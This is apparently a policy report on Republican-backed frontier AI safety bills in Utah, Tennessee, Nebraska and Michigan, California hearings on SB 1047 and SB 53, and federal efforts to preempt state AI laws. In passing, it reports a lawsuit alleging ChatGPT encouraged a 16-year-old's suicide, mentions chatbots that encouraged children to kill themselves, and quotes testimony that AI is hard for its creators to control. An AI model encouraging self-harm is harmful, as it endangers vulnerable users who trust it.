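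He presented HB 286 to a House committee on January 27, 2026, with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt beside him. He began with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. Raine's family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide.

The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven people who spoke for the bill and two against it. Most of the supporters came from groups concerned with parents, children and technology. The opponents came from the trade group TechNet and from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of new technology.

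The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, with six Republicans and two Democrats in favor and one member of each party absent. Doug Owens, a Democrat, moved to send the bill to the full House. The absent Republican, Colin Jack, voted on the next bill that afternoon, so he may have stepped out or chosen not to vote.

Axios reported on February 15 in *Scoop* (2026) that White House officials had begun urging Fiefia to drop HB 286 around the start of the month. On February 5 the Utah House put the bill on hold, or "circled" it. A week later the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate's Republican majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The office proposed no changes and gave no legal argument. A source told Axios that a White House official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

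The child-safety duties did not protect the bill. The law firm Mintz (2026) points out that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had suggested an exemption for child safety. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not specifically address the message about Fiefia's bill (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The administration could have accepted the child-protection plan and objected to everything else without contradicting itself, but it did not offer Fiefia that option.

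Republicans in Utah disagreed about how to respond to White House pressure over the AI bill. Governor Spencer Cox said "regulation should be left to the states", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood some of the administration's concerns about state rules that touch on national security. McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security but did not explain how the bill threatened it. Schultz planned to keep studying the bill while the House moved ahead with a narrower one on companion chatbots, according to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

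Elsewhere, fifty Republican state lawmakers also objected to the pressure, writing to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about it, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). An opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended the bill as a measured attempt at accountability.

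The House never voted on HB 286. It returned the bill to the Rules Committee in early March and struck its enacting clause on March 6, which formally killed it, according to the bill histories from Better Utah and PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286*.

HB 286 might have failed even without the White House letter, judging by the defeat of a bill on companion chatbots that Fiefia also sponsored. The House passed that bill 68 to 1 on February 20, and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438*. Republicans held about three quarters of the Senate's seats, so most of the no votes must have come from them. HB 286 imposed heavier duties and faced the administration's opposition, and it would have had to pass the same chamber.

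Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against Daniel McCay, a sitting Republican who had welcomed the bill's failure. He made AI central to his campaign and won the Republican primary in June 2026. He plans to continue working on AI policy in the Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Many factors affect a single local primary, but defying the White House on AI did not prevent Fiefia from winning the nomination.

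### From frontier bills to chatbot bills in Tennessee and Nebraska

Tennessee's bill had stronger backing than Utah's. Zachary was deputy speaker of the House, and LegiScan's *TN HB1898* lists 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat. Three House panels approved the bill in March 2026, by votes of 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0, when it still imposed duties on frontier developers.

On March 24, Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee that his bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Two weeks later, he told another committee that the White House had called that morning. He then backed an amendment that removed the frontier rules. He said the bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer. Only chatbots", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April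 9.

StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a smaller change, in which companies would still plan for catastrophic risks under a tighter definition. Yager's account is better evidence of what the final amendment did because he proposed it.

The House adopted an amendment on April 16 by 92 to 1 and passed the bill 94 to 0. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* list the amendment under the same drafting number as the Senate's, 17065, so the House probably approved the chatbot-only text. Democrats held only 24 of the 99 seats, so at least 70 Republicans voted yes. This was the widest Republican support for any of the four bills, but it is poor evidence of support for frontier regulation. The March committee votes are better evidence, though far fewer members took part.

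The Senate had sent its version of the bill back to the Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15, and the bill was dead by April 24 even though the White House's changes had been accepted. Tennessee legislators turned two other chatbot bills into requests for research, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state commission that studies policy. Only one chatbot bill became law in its original form that session, a ban on chatbots presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

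Storer's bill in Nebraska originally included risk-management and transparency duties like those in California and New York. White House officials spoke to lawmakers there too, and by April 9 an amendment had limited the bill to chatbots. One Republican legislator, whose name and state Axios did not give, complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

### What sponsors and opponents argued

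Republican sponsors most often cited protecting children as their reason. Zachary and Yager presented their bill as a way to protect Tennessee families, according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. Fiefia summarized his request to companies as "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and then asked the same for the public. This emphasis probably made the bills easier for conservative legislators to support. It also made the catastrophic-risk sections easier to give up, since sponsors could still present a chatbot bill as protecting children.

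Michigan's bill, introduced by a Republican, instead dealt entirely with catastrophic harm and contained no special duties for children. Witnesses at its hearing talked about losing control of AI. Doris testified that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control", according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*.

Fiefia also distrusted large technology companies, partly because he had worked for one. In *He once worked for Big Tech*, a 2025 interview with KSL.com, he said of ordinary users that "we were always the product". Progressives make the same complaint, but he combined it with a conservative argument about states' rights. He told AP that defending states mattered most when a fellow Republican was president, because it showed that the principle was sincere. He and his colleagues had taken this position before. Leading Utah House Republicans opposed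 a federal ban on state AI regulation in June 2025, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Inside Sources* (2025).

Republican opponents answered with familiar arguments about innovation. McCay told AP that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society and that he distrusted attempts to scare people into regulation. He also objected that HB 286 went beyond child safety by protecting whistleblowers and requiring public disclosure of risks, and said it would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business".

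McCay was right that the bill reached well beyond children. His prediction about Utah's economy is less convincing. The main duties depended on a developer's computing power and revenue, not its location, so a large company could not have escaped them by moving to Nevada. A developer might have withheld a product from Utah or decided not to invest there in protest, but small Utah companies would not have had to write new safety plans.

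The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that Lightner's bill and a companion bill creating AI-related crimes would push AI development out of the state, likely to Asia. The same reply applies here, although Michigan's yearly audits and quarterly reports would have cost developers more than Utah's disclosures.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made a different argument against Tennessee's bill. It warned that large providers might switch off AI features in the state to avoid the rules, hurting local accountants and contractors who relied on them. This is a more plausible way for the bill to affect small businesses, especially since it covered chatbot providers with as little as $25 million in revenue. NetChoice also objected to third-party audit requirements, but LegiList's summary of the bill describes only a requirement that companies explain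 how they use outside assessors.

### Why did the bills fail?

Most AI bills fail, no matter who writes them. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (Goodwin, 2026) counts more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1. That is about 7% of the bills, although some legislatures were still in session. If each of the four Republican bills had an independent 7% chance of passing, there would be about a 75% chance that all four would fail.

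These bills probably had better odds than that, because majority-party members sponsored them and several committees approved them unanimously. But even if each had a 30% chance of passing, all four would fail about 24% of the time. Most Democratic frontier bills also failed, and Illinois was the only state to pass one in 2026.

Party leaders' power to keep a bill from reaching a vote explains the failures better than opposition from ordinary Republican legislators does. In the recorded votes on the Utah and Tennessee bills, nobody voted against either bill in committee or on passage. The only no vote in Tennessee was on an amendment. In Utah, Schultz could stop HB 286 by leaving it on hold, without having to persuade House Republicans to vote against it.

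Industry groups lobbied against the bills in every state where the details are known. TechNet opposed the Utah bill, while NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Tennessee's. On April 13, after Yager had agreed to drop the frontier duties, CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, was still urging Tennessee representatives to vote no. Lobbying may have helped kill that bill in the Senate, but SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both became law despite opposition from trade groups.

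Federal pressure best explains why the Republican bills lost their frontier duties. In Tennessee, Yager said so. Nebraska's bill changed in the same way after similar contacts. In Utah, the House put the bill on hold after the calls to Fiefia had probably begun, and the speaker later cited the administration's concerns. The letter cannot have caused the hold, which came a week earlier, but it made a revival much less likely.

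The laws that Republican states did pass fit this explanation. Brennen finds that eight states under full Republican control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in 2026, compared with six under full Democratic control. Republican legislatures were willing to regulate AI companies that year, mostly on subjects such as child safety that Trump's order had exempted. The White House also had more influence over Republicans, who risked a quarrel with their own president, than over Democrats in Illinois.

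Pressure from Washington is a weaker explanation for why the remaining chatbot provisions failed. Tennessee's bill died after Yager made the changes the White House suggested, and Utah's Senate rejected a chatbot bill that the letter did not mention.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 stalled in a Republican-controlled House, with no known White House intervention against it. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the bill in July 2025 as having support from both parties. The House Judiciary Committee approved it without changes on September 10, three months before Trump's order, but the House sent it to committee again the next day, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668*. LegiList's *HB 4668* still listed it in committee the following March. Lightner was its only listed sponsor, which suggests that the bill was never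 a priority for her party.

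## What did legislators of each party say about catastrophic AI risk in debate?

Republican legislators in California mostly accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but questioned the bills meant to deal with it. Four of them spoke about SB 1047 or SB 53 at Assembly privacy committee hearings in 2024 and 2025, and none denied the risk. They asked whether the bills would work, whether the bills would hold back innovation, and whether anyone had had time to study them. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, raised some of the same doubts.

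Legislators said much more about their reasons in the hearings than on the floor of the California and New York senates, which passed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act with almost no discussion.

### One speaker on the floor

Scott Wiener was the only senator to speak about SB 1047 when the California Senate first passed it on May 21, 2024, although the presiding officer asked whether anyone else wanted to be heard. His speech was fewer than 400 words long in the CalMatters transcript. The Senate was trying to finish 110 bills that day and had dealt with 75 before dinner. SB 1047 was the fourth bill after the break.

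Republicans spoke against other bills that day, including a fund for highway signs meant to honor more women, penalties for cities that break state housing law, and a plan to study industrial emissions. Brian Jones, a Republican who had not voted on SB 1047 in committee five days earlier, explained why he had changed his mind about a bill on small-business lending but did not comment on SB 1047.

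Most of the seven senators who did not vote on SB 1047 were probably in the chamber. All eight Republicans had voted on a labor bill three items earlier. On the bill immediately before SB 1047, 38 senators voted, compared with 33 on SB 1047, so at least five who voted on the earlier bill did not vote on SB 1047. Their names are not in the transcript, but the counts are consistent with most Republicans choosing not to take a side.

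Only Andrew Gounardes, the author of the RAISE Act, spoke about it when New York's Senate passed it on June 12, 2025. The Senate passes bills without debate unless a senator asks to lay them aside, and nobody asked to lay aside the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) shows Tony Palumbo, a Republican who had sponsored the act, asking to lay aside two prison bills that day.

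Silence on the floor is weak evidence of what Republicans thought about catastrophic risk. A silent senator may agree with a bill, not care about it, or oppose it without wanting to say so. Members may also have already bargained in private, as they did in Illinois before the vote on SB 315.

### Who made which argument

The Assembly's privacy committee discussed SB 1047 on June 18, 2024, and SB 53 on July 16 and September 11, 2025. Six of its members spoke about the bills. Irwin and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, were Democrats. Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo and Joe Patterson were Republicans.

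For each argument, the table lists every member who raised it or agreed with it, in a question or a statement, at any of the three hearings. Each name appears only once per argument. The table leaves out witnesses and Wiener, who, as the author, had to answer every objection.

| Argument | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious dangers or needs safeguards | Bauer-Kahan | Dixon, Hoover, Macedo, Patterson |
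| The bill could hold back innovation | Irwin | Dixon, Patterson |
| California must avoid driving AI companies away | Irwin | Macedo |
| Federal action is weak or unlikely | Bauer-Kahan | Patterson |
| California should leave the issue to Congress | None | None |
| The United States must compete with China | None | None |
| Large technology companies cannot be trusted | None | None |
| Small firms need more attention | Bauer-Kahan | Dixon |
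| Members or companies need more time | Bauer-Kahan, Irwin | Dixon, Patterson |
| Some bad actors could escape the law | Bauer-Kahan | Dixon, Patterson |

The table shows how much the two parties' concerns overlapped. Each had members who worried about innovation and members who wanted more time. But six people on one committee are not a representative sample of their parties, and those who spoke were probably more interested in the subject than those who did not.

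Wiener was the only legislator at these hearings to express distrust of the large AI companies. He said in 2024 that the state should not simply rely on their promises, because nobody knew who would run them in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit. In Utah, a Republican, Doug Fiefia, made this argument.

### Did Republicans deny the danger?

At the 2024 hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024), Hoover told Wiener that there were "certainly some inherent risks with AI", along with big benefits. Patterson said he did not think Wiener's goal was crazy. He agreed that "something needs to happen" and doubted that Congress would ever act.

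Macedo said in July 2025 that she was reassured to hear everyone agree "that something needs to be done". Dixon was more skeptical, calling the word "catastrophic" frightening and asking how anyone would know whether the bill worked. In September she asked Wiener to describe the worst that could happen, and he mentioned models that help create biological weapons or make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. Dixon replied, "I don't disagree. Those are horrific events", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

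These remarks don't show that the four Republicans thought a catastrophe was likely. Hoover was speaking about AI in general, and Dixon agreed only that the events Wiener described would be terrible. Bauer-Kahan claimed consensus in 2024, pointing out that nobody had objected to the bill's definition of critical harm. But people can agree that a biological attack would be a disaster and still disagree about whether AI makes one more likely or whether a safety plan would prevent it.

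The Republicans also did not argue that the state was the wrong level of government to act. Patterson's doubts about Congress supported Wiener's case for a state law. Wiener said that a single federal law would be ideal and that Congress could override California if it passed a reasonable one.

Among Republican legislators, Utah Senator Daniel McCay came closest to denying catastrophic AI risk when he compared AI to fire and the wheel, but he was speaking to a reporter, not in debate.

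### What Republicans disliked about the bills

Patterson complained mainly that he had not had time to understand SB 1047. The committee had rewritten much of the bill, and the day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did. When Wiener called the bill "light touch", Patterson answered that "nobody else has described it to me quite that way". Even Bauer-Kahan, who supported the bill, preferred the word "reasonable".

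Patterson also wondered whether the internet would have developed as it did if California had regulated technology so heavily at the time. He said nobody knew where AI would lead, and he recognized that this was part of the reason for the bill. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan argued that this uncertainty was a reason to act, because by the time there was proof of harm it would be too late.

One of Patterson's questions exposed a weakness in Wiener's argument that the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower" than existing law. Wiener had said that anyone harmed by an AI model could already try to sue its developer, while under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only after a catastrophe that followed a failure to test. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop the other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. The bill would therefore have increased developers' legal risk, though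 perhaps only slightly, by adding a new kind of lawsuit to the existing ones.

Hoover asked the bill's opponents what a better balance would look like. A witness who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego said the state should enforce its laws against fraud and other misuse instead of restricting "linear algebra", the mathematics behind AI models. Wiener replied that this mathematics was now being used to build extremely powerful systems. They disagreed about whether to regulate a technology or its uses, and Newsom partly sided with the opponents on this point when he vetoed the bill that September.

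In 2025 Dixon and Patterson asked whether SB 53 would reach the people most likely to cause harm. Dixon doubted that criminals would "even care about following the law", and Patterson asked about developers outside California. Wiener said the law applied to any large developer doing business in the state. He also said companies could design their models to make misuse harder, but conceded that someone could always "go rogue". His answer dealt well with criminals who use a major company's model but was less convincing about a developer that breaks the law itself, though Bauer-Kahan suggested that whistleblowers inside such a company might warn the state.

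Dixon was the only Republican to discuss small firms. She seems to have worried that the bill was too lenient toward some of them, whereas the usual argument is about their costs. In July she said that a small company could raise a billion dollars and then do whatever it wanted with AI. In September she pointed out that dangerous developers might fall below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold and stay "under the radar".

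### A Democrat's doubts

Irwin questioned SB 1047 more thoroughly than any Republican on the committee. At the June 2024 hearing, she noted that opponents called the bill premature, and she asked what harm there would be in waiting. Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and that the damage had been done. Irwin also doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the new regulator in that version of the bill, and she asked whether Congress was working on anything similar.

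Her question about how long safety testing takes drew some of the few hard numbers in the debate. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that testing took less than ten weeks for the models then available. It cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, which would be less than 10% of the training cost for a $100 million model. METR took no position on the bill, and Painter warned that costs could vary between companies.

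These figures made it harder to argue that testing alone would stifle innovation. They were not relevant to the other objection, about lawsuits, which Wiener thought was the real reason for most of the opposition. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told Irwin that companies might develop AI in neighboring states instead. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring" because the law would cover them anyway if they did business in California.

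Irwin voted for SB 1047 that day but against it on the floor in August. She explained why in July 2025 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), in a speech that a Republican could also have given. She said she had not supported the bill partly because California needed "the right balance between safety and driving out innovation", and she thought Newsom's veto message had made the same point. She supported SB 53 but urged Wiener to settle his differences with its opponents.

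### How the arguments changed from 2024 to 2026

The debate over SB 1047 was largely about whether the bill required too much of companies. In 2025 Wiener presented SB 53 as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", and members asked fewer questions about lawsuits. Dixon asked instead whether transparency would achieve anything. Business groups still opposed the bill, but their witnesses were friendlier and proposed specific changes.

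Child safety began to come up in debate in 2025. Dixon asked in July whether SB 53 would deal with chatbots "creating horrible things", and Wiener said other bills would have to do that. By September Wiener was mentioning chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, though he admitted such cases might not meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. In 2026 Republican sponsors in Utah and Tennessee made children their main argument for frontier bills.

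In Illinois that year, John Curran complained about unqualified auditors. As Republicans had done in California, he criticized the remedy without disputing the danger.

### Did supporters give the bills a party meaning?

Wiener's most partisan remark was in his written author's statement on SB 53, which accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails". A Republican reading this could easily have taken the bill as a response to President Trump, but the remark did not lose it any Republican votes in the Senate that May.

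He had made a milder version of the argument before Trump returned to office. In his Senate speech of May 2024, he said that state action was more important because the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt. At the committee hearing a month later, he said that Congress had passed no major technology law since the 1990s except the TikTok ban, a record for which both parties shared the blame.

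By July 2025 Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so the same complaint applied more clearly to one party. Wiener said that Congress was doing "literally nothing" about AI and called the lack of a federal privacy law "despicable". He also attacked the failed proposal to block state AI laws, claiming it would have stopped states from protecting children against sexual deepfakes. He did not name the Republican Party, and he also criticized companies that had supported the proposal.

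California Senator Scott Wiener tried to present his bills as bipartisan. His office called the Assembly's 2024 vote on SB 1047 "bipartisan", and in 2025 he told a committee that the bill had won bipartisan support in both houses. This was barely true of the Assembly, where only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes, and it may not have been true of the Senate. Neither Mathis nor Waldron was on the privacy committee in 2024, so its hearing does not explain their votes.

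Nobody at the three hearings on frontier AI was as openly partisan as Alex Lee, a Democrat, was in an August 2024 Assembly debate over home loans for undocumented immigrants. Lee twice referred to "the other side of the aisle" and mocked Republicans for suddenly supporting government help with housing, according to CalMatters. At the AI hearings, Patterson joked with Wiener about the size of his bills, and Macedo asked to join the discussions about SB 53.

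Supporters made the bills somewhat partisan, mainly by contrasting California with Washington. This probably mattered less than business groups' objections, which members of both parties repeated at the hearings, but it gave national Republicans some material they could use to portray the bills as attacks on the president.

### Friendly words and later votes

Republicans' remarks at the hearings were a poor guide to their votes. In July 2025 Macedo told Wiener, "I do look forward to supporting it on the Floor", but she voted against a milder version in September. Patterson said in 2024 that he was not announcing opposition to SB 1047, but he voted against it in August. Hoover, who had asked what a better balance would look like, opposed both bills on the floor.

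Dixon asked the most skeptical questions about SB 53, but a day after the September hearing she was the only one of the four to vote for it on the floor.

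## How did federal Republicans turn state frontier laws into a dispute about blue states?

During 2025, White House officials and some Republicans in Congress argued that Democratic states, especially California, were setting AI rules for the whole country. They said little about what frontier laws required. Their most detailed complaints were about a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which does not deal with catastrophic risk. They twice failed to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress, partly because other Republicans defended the states.

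In July 2026, three House Republicans and three House Democrats introduced a bill that would override the state frontier laws but put most of the same duties, and some stricter ones, into federal law. By then the argument in Congress was mainly about whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. President Trump was still sending mixed signals about how strict he wanted them to be.

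### Fifty states or blue states?

Trump mostly complained about the number of separate state regimes regulating AI. On November 18, 2025, he wrote on Truth Social that the country needed one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", or China would catch up. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on December 12 that there were "fifty different states running in fifty different directions", according to Insurance Journal (2025). He thought this would be hardest on startups.

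That complaint applies to Texas as much as to California. Sacks made a more partisan argument to conservatives who wanted Republican states to pass their own laws against political bias in chatbots. That December, he wrote that such laws would have "limited effectiveness when Blue States like California have the most market power" (quoted by MRC Free Speech America, 2025, a conservative project). He concluded that only a federal law could prevent bias.

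Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had used similar language in July 2025, when the Senate rejected a ban he supported. The Associated Press reported that he blamed, among others, Governor Newsom and left-wing groups that wanted "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". Conservative commentators went further. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on everyone else. The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* made a similar case on national security grounds.

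Sacks had a point about market power, since a company can't easily train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, and anyone in the country can read a safety plan published to satisfy California. Democrats in California and Illinois approvingly made much the same observation when they defended their laws.

The "patchwork" complaint fits frontier laws less well because the three states' laws are similar, except that Illinois requires outside audits and New York requires registration and fees.

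Resentment of California's influence is also older and broader than the argument over AI. In August 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and two colleagues introduced resolutions against the state's vehicle emissions waivers. His office said they wanted to stop California's policies from "becoming national standards without congressional approval".

### "Woke AI" and catastrophic risk

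Federal officials often discussed frontier laws and bias laws together. On the *All-In* podcast in the fall of 2025, Sacks said a state "regulatory frenzy" was encouraging "woke AI" and might push diversity requirements onto developers. MeriTalk reports that he pointed to recent legislation in Colorado and California, including California's SB 53.

The charge doesn't fit SB 53, which has no rules on bias or diversity. It fits Colorado's law better. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* quotes Sacks objecting that Colorado had outlawed AI decisions with a "disparate impact" on a protected group, meaning decisions that affect the group worse, even unintentionally. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a law would lead developers to distort their models' answers, but that dispute doesn't concern biological weapons or loss of control.

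Sacks also had a separate objection to frontier regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of using fear to win regulations that would favor it over smaller companies. SB 53's revenue threshold weakens his claim about smaller companies, but his objection was about safety rules, and critics of Illinois's SB 315 later repeated it.

Trump's executive order on state AI laws went through the same shift toward bias. A draft leaked in November 2025 criticized California's frontier law, SB 53, as a burdensome reaction to speculative dangers. The version Trump signed in December used Colorado's discrimination law as its example and did not mention SB 53. His staff may have thought Colorado's law was easier to attack, or they may have wanted to avoid arguing publicly against planning for catastrophes.

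### Six attempts to override state laws

This table covers the main federal efforts from 2025 to 2026 and how each would have affected California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Attempt | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025 | California and New York could have passed them but not enforced them | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill provision, November to December 2025 | Would probably have blocked both | Left out of the bill |
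| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | Both stay in force, but the federal government may sue or withhold money | Signed |
| Great American AI Act, June 4, 2026 | Suspended for three years and replaced by federal duties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | Overrides their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In committee in September 2026 |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Would override state laws, to an unknown extent | No text by mid-September 2026 |

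### The 99 to 1 vote

House Republicans passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. It included no federal safety requirements to replace those laws, so frontier developers would have had no catastrophic-risk rules until Congress wrote some.

Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter, five-year version with him that had exceptions for child safety and musicians' rights over their voices. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do on July 1.

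The tally exaggerates Republican opposition. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. As with several state votes on frontier bills, many of the last votes probably came from senators who saw no reason to be on the losing side. Still, Republican votes alone could have saved the ban, and its supporters could not find enough of them.

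They tried again in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and others sought to attach similar language to the annual defense bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Republicans including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, Senator Josh Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis resisted, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Congress left the language out despite "intense pressure" from Trump and the technology industry (Axios 2025, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*).

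### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) on December 11, with Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick present. The order seeks to limit state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

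A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this order relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states, for example on the grounds that their laws interfere with interstate commerce. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. Commerce also had to set conditions for states to keep receiving money from a federal broadband program, and other departments had to consider similar conditions on their grants, as the ABA Journal explains.

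One instruction could apply directly to frontier laws. Commerce had to look for state laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure, so a lawyer challenging either one would probably start with the First Amendment, though governments require companies in many other industries to disclose risks.

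In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected the administration to target the most comprehensive laws in Colorado and California. Sacks was less definite in an interview the day after Trump signed the order, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company was known to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. This may be partly because the RAISE Act and the main duties in SB 315 had not yet taken effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did sue California in December 2025, but over AB 2013, a separate law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

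Trump's order did not deter Democratic governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Newsom himself made the dispute more partisan by accusing Trump and Sacks of "running a con" to enrich themselves and their associates in the Office of the Governor of California's statement *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025).

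### Republicans who defended the states

Republican opposition to preemption was broad. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas did the same. Greene, who had voted for the bill in the House, said she would have voted no if she had known it contained the moratorium, which she said violated states' rights.

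The objections continued after the executive order. DeSantis pointed out that only Congress could override a state law. Axios reported that some Republican governors and supporters of Trump's movement saw the order as too broad and a gift to AI companies. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah and fifty Republican state lawmakers also objected to White House pressure on states.

Few of these Republicans defended frontier laws specifically. The governors wanted to protect their own states' laws, and Blackburn was especially worried about children and Tennessee's musicians. A Republican could oppose the moratorium without wanting any state to require catastrophic-risk plans. The opposition therefore shows that the party was divided over state power, but it is weaker evidence of a division over frontier regulation.

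Hawley is an exception. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to join a federal testing program before releasing their systems. That would be a stronger control than anything in SB 53.

### Obernolte and Trahan write a bipartisan draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House again asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", this time in a written framework quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it a step in the right direction in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026) but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

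Two days later, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have replaced the state laws it blocked with federal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, a term the draft defined almost exactly as California does. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

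In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use the models. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could reach all three laws.

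The draft would have overridden other California laws, including AB 2013 and part of SB 942. Most Republicans in the California Assembly had supported SB 942, a law on AI-generated content, in 2024.

The draft drew opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

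### What the FRONTIER Act would do

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democratic sponsors (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia).

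The comparison below uses the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

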